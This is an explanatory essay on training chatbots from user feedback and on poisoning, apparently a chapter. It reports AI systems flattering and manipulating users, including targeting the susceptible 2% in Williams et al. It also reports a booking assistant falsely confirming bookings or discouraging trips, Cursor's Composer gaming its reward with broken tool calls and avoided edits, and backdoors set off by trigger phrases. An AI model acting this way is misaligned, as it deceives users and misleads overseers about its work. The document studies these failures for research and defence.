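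By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behavior even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily have since worked on the same problem.

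Both accounts appeared within days of the rollback, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see how much of the flattery remained. The accounts are therefore good evidence of what the tests missed, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs data contributed.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions comes closer to isolating the effect of users' approval. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores come from the reward model trained on annotators' judgments.

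| | No weight on hearts | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version gained about 280 hearts per million answers, but its average helpfulness score across a broad set of prompts fell by 16%. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

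Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, although the goodbyes had not caused the hearts. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

Meta had reasons to trust hearts as a measure. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of answers on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten earlier versions of the model, the predicted number of hearts also correlated at 0.95 with the actual number. But Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts, and a measure that tracks quality well can stop doing so once a model is optimized for it, as in the flattery example. The heart-based reward model was also poor at distinguishing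 true answers from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

Han and colleagues limited the damage by choosing the moderate weight. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This should discourage pointless goodbyes, though it wouldn't discourage flattery that the helpfulness model also scores highly.

### Why people trust flattering advice

People can approve of a flattering chatbot even when it leaves them worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's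 behavior in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a separate set of 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as deception and forgery.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and the rest got one that did not.

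| Effect of the flattering replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of people who had read flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

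Part of the explanation is that people like to think well of themselves, and a flattering reply lets them do so without changing anything. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had less reason to suspect anything was missing. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. A warning label may not help much, because participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less but changed their minds about the conflict just as much.

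In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants probably deserved support. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the extra confidence came from the chatbot, not the facts of the conflict. A bigger limitation is that the study had no neutral condition, so the differences combine the appeal of flattery with the unpleasantness of criticism. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

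OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but these results suggest that flattery may do well on that measure too if a company judges satisfaction by whether users come back. Cheng and colleagues asked only about people's intentions after one conversation, though, and users could tire of flattery over months, as they did of clickbait in Facebook's two-year experiment.

### How a model can target 2% of its users

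The exploitation becomes harder to detect if a chatbot flatters only the people who respond to flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval could produce this selective flattery. They trained small language models, mainly one with eight billion weights, over several rounds. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the replies, and the training used only the conversations with especially high or low ratings.

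The experiment covered four kinds of conversation. In the first set of tests, all the simulated users would reward the harmful behavior.

| Conversation | What the user saw or wanted | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | The user was tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this | To report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
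| Advice on a decision | The user was unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question revealed an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had safety training and rarely did these things, except in some of the conversations about decisions. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

Most people asking for support would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated that task with a population in which only some users were susceptible. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. The prompts included background on each user, and the susceptible ones seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention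 gullibility, so the model could learn to use other cues.

Average approval shows why training favors this. If $A$ is the approval rate in each group, then

$$A_{\text{average}} = 0.98\,A_{\text{others}} + 0.02\,A_{\text{susceptible}}$$

A chatbot that treats everyone alike would lose far more approval from the 98% than it could gain from the susceptible 2%. But if it can tell the groups apart, it can gain approval from both. A smaller susceptible group makes the pattern harder to learn, but doesn't change which behavior scores best.

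Averages also hide the result from the developer. Suppose everyone rates the chatbot 5 out of 10, and a new version raises the ratings of 2% of users to 10 by encouraging their worst ideas. The mean becomes

$$0.98 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 10 = 5.1$$

The mean has risen by only 0.1, which the developer would count as an improvement. Reading conversations is a better check, but a reviewer who picks 100 users at random has a 13% chance of picking no one from the susceptible group. Splitting the results by group would reveal the problem only if the developer knew which groups to compare.

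Paid raters are safer in this respect. A chatbot usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. A user's own messages give it much more information about the person who will judge its answer.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, the harmful behavior in the support conversations barely decreased. But the model scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked. The tests were already weak at detecting the harm, since training on approval often left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

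Next, they had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four setups they tried was consistently best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from traveling, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter missed this. Users may find this harder to detect than a false confirmation, which they would have discovered when they tried to travel.

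In the support and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave badly from the remaining borderline ones.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, although its training had not included any written reasoning. A developer who checked this reasoning for signs of bad intent might be reassured.

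All this evidence comes from simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to approve of bad answers in certain situations, so it can't show how many real people would do so. In the task about decisions, the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of such people, and this seems right, since they found no clear minimum below 2%.

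Real feedback is also much scarcer. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand answers, 2% of users would supply only about 20 hearts in a million answers. That may be too few to learn from, but a company with a billion logged answers would have 20,000 such hearts. The models were small and are now old, but similar behavior appeared in another family of models with up to 27 billion weights, so it was not specific to one model. Testing this on real people in distress would be unethical, so stronger evidence will probably have to come from companies examining their own products.

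### Cursor's live training

The strongest case for training on real users comes from programming. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' responses to it. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from current use, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs its standard tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. Because a cycle takes only about five hours, nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update. With older data, training would be more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helped.

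In an A/B test, after this training, Composer 1.5's edits remained in customers' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, but they are more meaningful than extra hearts because programmers have a practical reason to delete bad code.

The model also found two ways to game its reward. Composer works partly through tool calls, which are commands to do things such as open a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point, a failed one costs 1 point, and a discarded one counts as 0. If the chance of success is $p$, a real attempt earns on average

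$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, which makes a broken tool call the better choice. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also exploited the reward by asking for clarification when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Clarifying questions are often useful, but this reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward. Avoiding difficult edits may also raise the share of edits that users keep, so that measure can improve while the product gets worse.

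### When real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to do, so they object when the model fails, and each hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. As they acknowledge, this argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

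Both of Composer's tricks appeared during training on real users, and neither depended on fooling anyone. A programmer could see that the model had asked a question instead of writing code, but the reward did not count this as a failure. Cursor says it discovered the question-asking through its own monitoring. Live use therefore gives a developer more chances to notice a hack, but the developer still has to monitor the model's behavior.

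Simulations have similar problems. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model whose main reinforcement learning took place in simulated coding sessions. During training, the model began to leave long reasoning in code comments, and at times it used no tool except the command line. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits. For Composer 2.5, the company created many more artificial tasks, including some where the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and pass its tests. Cursor reports that creating tasks on this scale can cause unexpected reward hacking. Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes tell it is in a simulation and behave differently there. Live training avoids this problem because the model learns from real use.

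Whether users are hard to fool depends on what they can check before they react.

| What the user receives | Evidence when they react | When the fault comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| A program that crashes | An error message | Within minutes |
| A program with a security hole | It runs and does what they asked | After an attack, or never |
| A false flight confirmation | A message that the booking succeeded | When no ticket arrives |
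| One-sided advice about a conflict | They feel better | Perhaps never |

Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so its argument is convincing for the program that crashes but not for the one with a security hole, and it hardly applies to personal advice. A company could wait a month to see whether an edit survived, but by then it might have released more than a hundred newer versions. With short cycles, each bad version reaches fewer people, but slow harm has less time to appear before the next update. OpenAI took about two days to recognize the problem with GPT-4o, and a company working at Cursor's fastest pace could release nine versions in that time.

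Jackson and colleagues expect coding models to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a finished result. They think this feedback will be less frequent but will show more clearly whether the whole job worked. However, users may check less of the code when there is more of it.

### Learning from complaints in chat logs

Developers can also learn from users' conversations, because a complaint often identifies what was wrong with the answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried the same request again and included feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. A developer who trained only on approval would ignore most of the available information.

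Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they trained small models on such feedback. Encouraging answers that users had praised and discouraging those they had criticized sometimes made the models worse, probably in part because some of the praise was for going along with improper requests. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained the small models on those answers. For one model, using the complaints raised the score on 80 short, hand-written questions from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. But on longer requests from real users, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that these longer requests already said clearly what the user wanted, so a model that had learned to guess at unspoken wishes followed them less closely.

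Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the evaluation was partly to blame. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. Then they asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with the complaint and 42.7% without it.

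They then looked at the cases where only the version written with the complaint had fixed the error. When the large model had written both versions, another language model acting as judge preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. Errors that a model can't find without help also seem harder for a model to notice when judging. Liu and colleagues' scores also came from a language model, so they may have missed some real improvements. With complaints from real conversations, the judge did even worse, and only 34% of the time chose the answer that had addressed the complaint. That figure is less reliable, because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on which answers had addressed the complaint.

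Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on them, so their results don't show that training on complaints works. Jin and colleagues had a model with eight billion weights rewrite its answers in response to users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. The trained model followed instructions and adapted to individual users better than the versions they compared it with. Filtering was essential, and they threw out any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original.

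*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for training a model on users' follow-up messages, without requiring a rewrite. The method shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each word in the original answer. If the user points out an error, the words that expressed it should become less likely. Training then moves the model toward these revised probabilities, so that it gives a better answer the first time. Training on real conversations this way improved results on standard tests without reducing the model's other abilities.

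Both methods used logs that researchers had already collected, so the model in training couldn't influence the people whose messages it learned from. A company that trains repeatedly on complaints about its own chatbot loses that protection. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment avoided bad ratings by talking people out of their trips, and a chatbot trained to reduce complaints could similarly learn to discourage people from complaining. If complaints fell, the company would have to check whether this had happened or the answers had improved.

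## Malicious teachers: Tay and the poisoning of feedback

Unlike users who reward flattery, malicious teachers intend harm. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. Most retellings overstate the evidence that Tay was poisoned, meaning corrupted by harmful examples or ratings put into its training data.

### What happened to Tay

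Microsoft designed Tay to chat like a young American woman and told people it would get smarter the more they talked to it. Within hours, some users had got it to make racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks. It posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft took it offline.

On March 25, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*, and said they had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not describe. A spokesperson had already accused users of abusing Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft did not say how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how organized the attack was.

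An offensive post could have come about in at least four ways, and only the last involves learning from that day's users.

| Source of the post | Would it change replies to other users? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A user told Tay to repeat the words | No | Many of the worst posts were repetitions |
| Tay responded to what the user had just written | No | Likely, since chatbots generally work this way |
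| Microsoft's original training data | Yes, from the start | Microsoft built Tay largely from public data, which it said it had filtered |
| Tay learned from users after the launch | Yes, more and more | Microsoft said Tay learned from conversations, but never published how much |

Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, and that people then shared the results without context. A program that learns nothing could have produced the same text, even though in a screenshot it looks like an opinion Tay had formed. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built in this ability to repeat or Tay picked it up.

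Some posts were not repetitions. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." The answer could have come from that day's users, from the public data, or from earlier messages in the same conversation. eWeek described Tay as repeating users at first and later generating its own offensive posts. That change could have happened because Tay was learning from users or because users were getting better at provoking it.

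A better test would compare Tay's answers to the same neutral question in its first and fifteenth hours, when asked by people who had taken no part in the abuse. Microsoft may have been able to check this from its logs, but it has not published such a comparison or said how often it updated the model. The surviving tweets are a poor substitute because Microsoft's staff may have edited some of them. A *Washington Post* reporter suspected that they had begun doing so after Tay gave several almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

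Microsoft had prepared for some abuse. Tay gave safe, canned answers on certain subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. The company also had experience with Xiaoice, a similar chatbot in China. Ars Technica reported that Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. According to Motherboard, Lee noted in his apology that Xiaoice had not faced the kind of abuse that Tay did.

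The comparison suggests that Tay's users mattered as well as its design, but Tay and Xiaoice also differed in language, audience and platform rules. Chinese platforms censor political speech heavily, and a user who provokes a chatbot into an insult in a private chat has no audience to impress. Xiaoice's record was good evidence of how ordinary users would behave but much weaker evidence about attackers, because a few determined people can search for the one request that millions of others never thought to make.

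### Grok and the posts it replied to

In July 2025, Grok, a much more capable chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, failed in a similar way when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 restored some old instructions, which Grok then received along with users' posts. They included instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and to keep the reply engaging. If people had already posted hate speech in a thread, Grok tended to produce more of it.

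xAI identified these lines by running experiments on the instructions. It removed the old code after 16 hours and later published the new system prompt. It described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). On this account, users' posts affected the replies only through the prompt, so xAI could fix the problem without retraining anything.

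xAI had an interest in blaming leftover code. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to an instruction that xAI had added the previous weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on July 8. Both instructions could have contributed. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, so provocation can't be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, xAI's revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect statements backed by empirical evidence, and told Grok to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be manipulating it.

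### A teacher's influence

A teacher's influence is the change in the trained system caused by that person's data. If $f$ measures some behavior, such as how often a chatbot gives a particular false answer, then teacher $k$'s influence is

$$I_k = f(\text{trained on all the data}) - f(\text{trained without } k\text{'s data})$$

A user who made Tay repeat a slur had no influence in this sense unless Microsoft later trained on the exchange, no matter how many people saw the tweet. If xAI's account is right, the people whose posts Grok echoed had no influence either. Both cases caused real harm, but it would have ended with the conversation.

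Each member of a group can also have zero influence even when the group controls the result. Suppose a system gives the answer with the most votes, and 500 honest users vote for the true answer while 600 attackers vote for the false one. Removing all 600 attackers would reverse the answer, but removing any one of them would change nothing, so each has zero influence. A developer who checked users one at a time would conclude that nobody was responsible.

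Measuring a person's influence exactly requires retraining the system without their data. This is easy for a small spam filter but takes far too much computation to do for every user of a large language model. Researchers therefore usually add a known amount of bad data to a clean set and measure what changes.

### Share or number?

For a simple average, the share of bad data matters. Suppose 250 people give a book one star out of spite. The average falls to 4.2 if 1,000 honest readers have given it five stars, but only to 4.99 if 100,000 have.

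A language model can behave differently in different situations, so the more useful figure is the attackers' share of the examples about one particular situation. Suppose they add $b$ examples of it to $N$ honest ones, and the situation comes up in a share $s$ of the honest examples. The attackers' share of that situation is

$$\frac{b}{b + sN}$$

If attackers add 250 false documents about a subject that appears in one honest document in 10,000, their share of the documents about it depends on the amount of honest data. With a million honest documents, 100 cover the subject, so the attackers' share is 71%. Increasing the honest data to 100 million documents cuts their share to 2.4%. But if the attackers use a phrase that nobody else writes, $s$ is zero and their share is 100% for any $N$.

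Kearns and Li's limit applies to the average error, so it has little bearing on such a phrase. The formula for the attackers' share is only a rough guide, though, because it is based on the number of examples and not on how a network learns from them. A network might forget 250 documents among billions of others, or a larger network might need fewer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They were from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a certain phrase.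 Such a phrase is called a trigger, and the planted behavior it sets off is called a backdoor.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training text in 250 bad documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Result with 100 bad documents | Failed | Failed |
| Result with 250 bad documents | Worked | Worked |

The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. When the researchers varied the amount of clean text for models of the same size, the number of bad documents again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

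Most of the study concerned pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from text collected mainly from the web. People who write web pages are teachers too, though few think of themselves that way. Fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of chosen examples, is closer to learning from a chatbot's users. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, for a given number of bad examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack worked.

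### How far the result extends

Gibberish is easy to measure but fairly harmless. Anthropic cautioned that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for models above 13 billion weights or for more complex behaviors, such as writing insecure code. Later training can also weaken a planted behavior. When Souly and colleagues continued training one model on clean text alone, its language-switching backdoor slowly faded. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the full process of turning such a model into a chatbot.

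Two later studies tested whether planted behavior survives further training, and their results differ on the effect of model size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that behavior planted during pretraining could survive later training on clean data, more often in larger models, up to four billion weights. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival. After the models had learned to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect, while one ten times larger kept less than 15%.

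The difference may lie in what the researchers planted. Graf and colleagues' examples included aircraft makers and drug companies. Ordinary text contains a great deal about both, and a larger model may learn more from it, which could counteract the planted material. Ordinary text would not counteract a planted response to an unusual cue in the same way. But this is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and different later training. The largest model in either study was also tiny by 2026 standards.

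Graf and colleagues also estimated that a comment left on a page picked from a large web crawl had about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Most web pages have no comment section, and the programs that clean web text discard most of the pages that do. They calculated that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents through. That is feasible with automated posting, but it is a much bigger job than writing 250 documents.

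Clean data can even strengthen a planted behavior. In one harmless example from *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on outdated names of American birds, always in reply to a user called Michael. When Michael asked about other things, the model replied in a 19th-century manner only 8% of the time. After the researchers added examples that gave other users current bird names, that figure rose to 72%. They suggest that the first examples left it unclear whether the old names depended on the user being Michael or on the question being about birds, and that the added examples ruled out the second explanation.

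A developer could therefore test a batch of data by itself, find it harmless, and still get a backdoor after mixing it with good data. Clarke and colleagues' results agree with the 2025 study in one respect, which is that a minimum number of bad examples was still necessary however many clean ones they added.

Share does matter for a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data without planting any trigger, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative loss was roughly

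$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the model and on how long it had trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to corrupt more data as the training set grows. An attacker who wants one rare behavior may not.

### Votes from a single user

A chatbot user who can only vote on answers has much less control than someone who can write training documents, but may still have enough to do damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred votes from one simulated user could shift a small model's factual answers, and that thousands of ordinary votes diluted the effect only a little. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the effect persisted under a second training method.

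The weak dilution is less surprising given that the ordinary votes were about unrelated matters, so $s$ in the formula above was close to zero. A false claim about a topic many users ask about would meet more opposition, provided those users know the right answer.

The tests also left out most of the steps between a user's vote and a commercial model. Hilel and colleagues used one model with seven billion parameters and only a few topics, and they note that companies may already filter out such votes without saying so. A company may also limit how much each account contributes, or give votes a small weight relative to other rewards, as Meta did with hearts. A larger model might be less likely to learn a false claim because it was trained on more text that contradicts it, or it might learn the claim faster because it learns more from each example. Outsiders can't settle these questions because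 companies seldom publish how they turn votes into training data. The study is good evidence that votes can teach a model facts as well as tone, but it doesn't estimate how many votes it would take to change ChatGPT or Claude.

### Attacks on working systems

Spammers have a financial reason to attack systems that learn from users, and they have done so for years. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that advanced spam groups regularly tried to skew the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

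These reports are a good target because few honest users look through their spam folder and confirm that each message belongs there, so little honest feedback may offset an attacker's false reports about a message. Google's recommendations included limiting how much of the training data any small group of users could supply and comparing each new filter with the old one before release. Bursztein described the episodes as attempts, so they show that attackers are persistent but not that they succeeded.

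In recommender systems, the usual attack is fake engagement, such as bought views, likes and followers. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with the owner of Devumi, a company that had filled more than 32,000 orders for fake YouTube views. Most buyers were probably strategic rather than malicious teachers. They wanted their own videos to look popular, not to make YouTube worse, but the fake views were still bad training data.

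Some people fake engagement to collect payments and affect recommendations only as a side effect. In 2024 US prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith with using automated accounts to play songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. They said he spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single song would attract attention. This would also have limited the effect on recommendations, since no song would have looked like a hit.

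Platforms respond by removing plays and accounts they judge to be fake, and Spotify began charging labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming. Platforms publish much more about what they remove than about what they miss and how it changes people's recommendations, so the amount of fake engagement is easier to document than its harm to what the systems learn.

Public leaderboards for chatbots are another target. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between pairs of anonymous answers, and these votes determine each model's rank. A high rank is valuable publicity. The votes can also become training data, as they did for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models.

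Small numbers of votes matter when models are close together. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 comparisons against opponents of equal strength, and an attacker adds 500 votes for it. Its win rate rises from 50% to 52.4%. On the rating scale used in chess, this is a gain of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

If the next three models are within 15 points, the attacker has moved it up three places.

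Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that about a thousand votes could change the rankings on a site with no protection against bots. They tested this on an offline copy rather than attacking the live site, and worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defenses. The site already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and its developers began adding logins and tests to tell people from programs.

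Some people now openly try to mislead AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post falsehoods, hoping AI companies will collect them. They once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary usually relies on pages the system has just retrieved, so this may have been closer to the Grok episode than to poisoning. The false posts could still enter a later model's training data.

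### How serious is the danger?

The main argument for treating malicious users as a leading danger comes from the experiments. If the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data, attacks become easier as companies collect more data, because attackers get more places to put their examples and don't need many more of them. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The possible damage is also growing as companies give chatbots access to files, email and payments.

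The case against treating malicious teachers as a major threat rests on what has happened so far. Tay may have learned little from its attackers, and by xAI's account Grok learned nothing from the posts it echoed. The Gmail attacks were attempts, and the leaderboard study was a simulation. By contrast, the GPT-4o update reached a large share of ChatGPT's users, and the feedback that probably made it worse came mostly from people who meant no harm. Anthropic adds that the main limit on attackers is the difficulty of getting their data into a training set, and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack. Someone who wants a chatbot to say something outrageous can also usually do it faster by manipulating the conversation, as Tay's users did.

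The lack of documented harm is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. If spammers broke Gmail's filter, millions of people would see spam in their inboxes within hours, so the absence of such failures is good evidence that the defenses work. A hidden trigger would produce no complaints until someone used it, and perhaps not even then. A company that found one might also keep quiet about it.

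For everyday faults such as flattery, rolling stops and misleading headlines, sincere teachers are a bigger problem than malicious ones, because they are far more numerous and their errors are often biased in the same direction. But a developer can't estimate the risk of deliberate backdoors from the quality of ordinary feedback, because honest users have no reason to coordinate on a secret phrase.

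## Filtering bad feedback and bad demonstrations

A developer who wants to keep bad teaching out of a product has to decide which examples to train on, which people to learn from, and whether to release the resulting model. The developer can judge an example by comparing its label with the prediction of a model trained on other data, and a person by looking at everything that person has submitted. The developer has to test the finished model's behavior to judge it.

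These decisions need different evidence because a troll may label some messages correctly, an honest user sometimes presses the wrong button, and a model trained on carefully filtered data can still behave badly.

### Meta's test with simulated trolls

In 2022 Ju and colleagues at Meta measured how well developers can filter examples and people when many teachers are hostile. Their test, SafetyMix, uses the simple task of telling safe chat messages from unsafe ones. They took messages with reliable labels, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and falsified some of the labels. Half the users were helpers, who labeled everything correctly, and half were trolls, with only one kind of troll in each run.

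The training set had only 200 messages, or about 20 users' worth, because the task would have been too easy with more. This probably makes filtering look more valuable than it would be with plenty of data. The standard trolls flipped 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can average out random flips at that rate, but it needs far more examples.

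The filters relied on cross-checking, which Ju and colleagues carried out in these steps:

1. Split the training messages into three parts.
2. Train a classifier on two parts and have it predict the labels in the third. Repeat this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.
3. Remove messages whose label differs from the prediction, remove users who have too many such messages, or do both.
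4. Train the final classifier on the remaining messages.

The researchers tested the final classifier on 1,000 correctly labeled messages. The error in the table is the average of its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would give an error of 50%. "Perfect removal" uses the researchers' record of which labels were false.

| Trolls' behavior | No filter | Remove suspect messages | Remove suspect users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
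|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 80% of labels (standard trolls) | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Flip 80% of labels on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Submit only subtle abuse, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

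With no trolls, the error was 4%. Even perfect removal of the trolls left it slightly higher, because fewer messages remained to learn from.

Removing whole users worked less well than removing messages because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. The combined filter could be more lenient with users because it then checked the messages of those it kept. Against standard trolls, it caught 83% of the bad messages, while each method alone caught just under 70%. Only 54% of the messages it removed were bad, but removing the false labels still helped the final classifier more than losing good ones hurt it.

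Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message a score based partly on the user's other messages:

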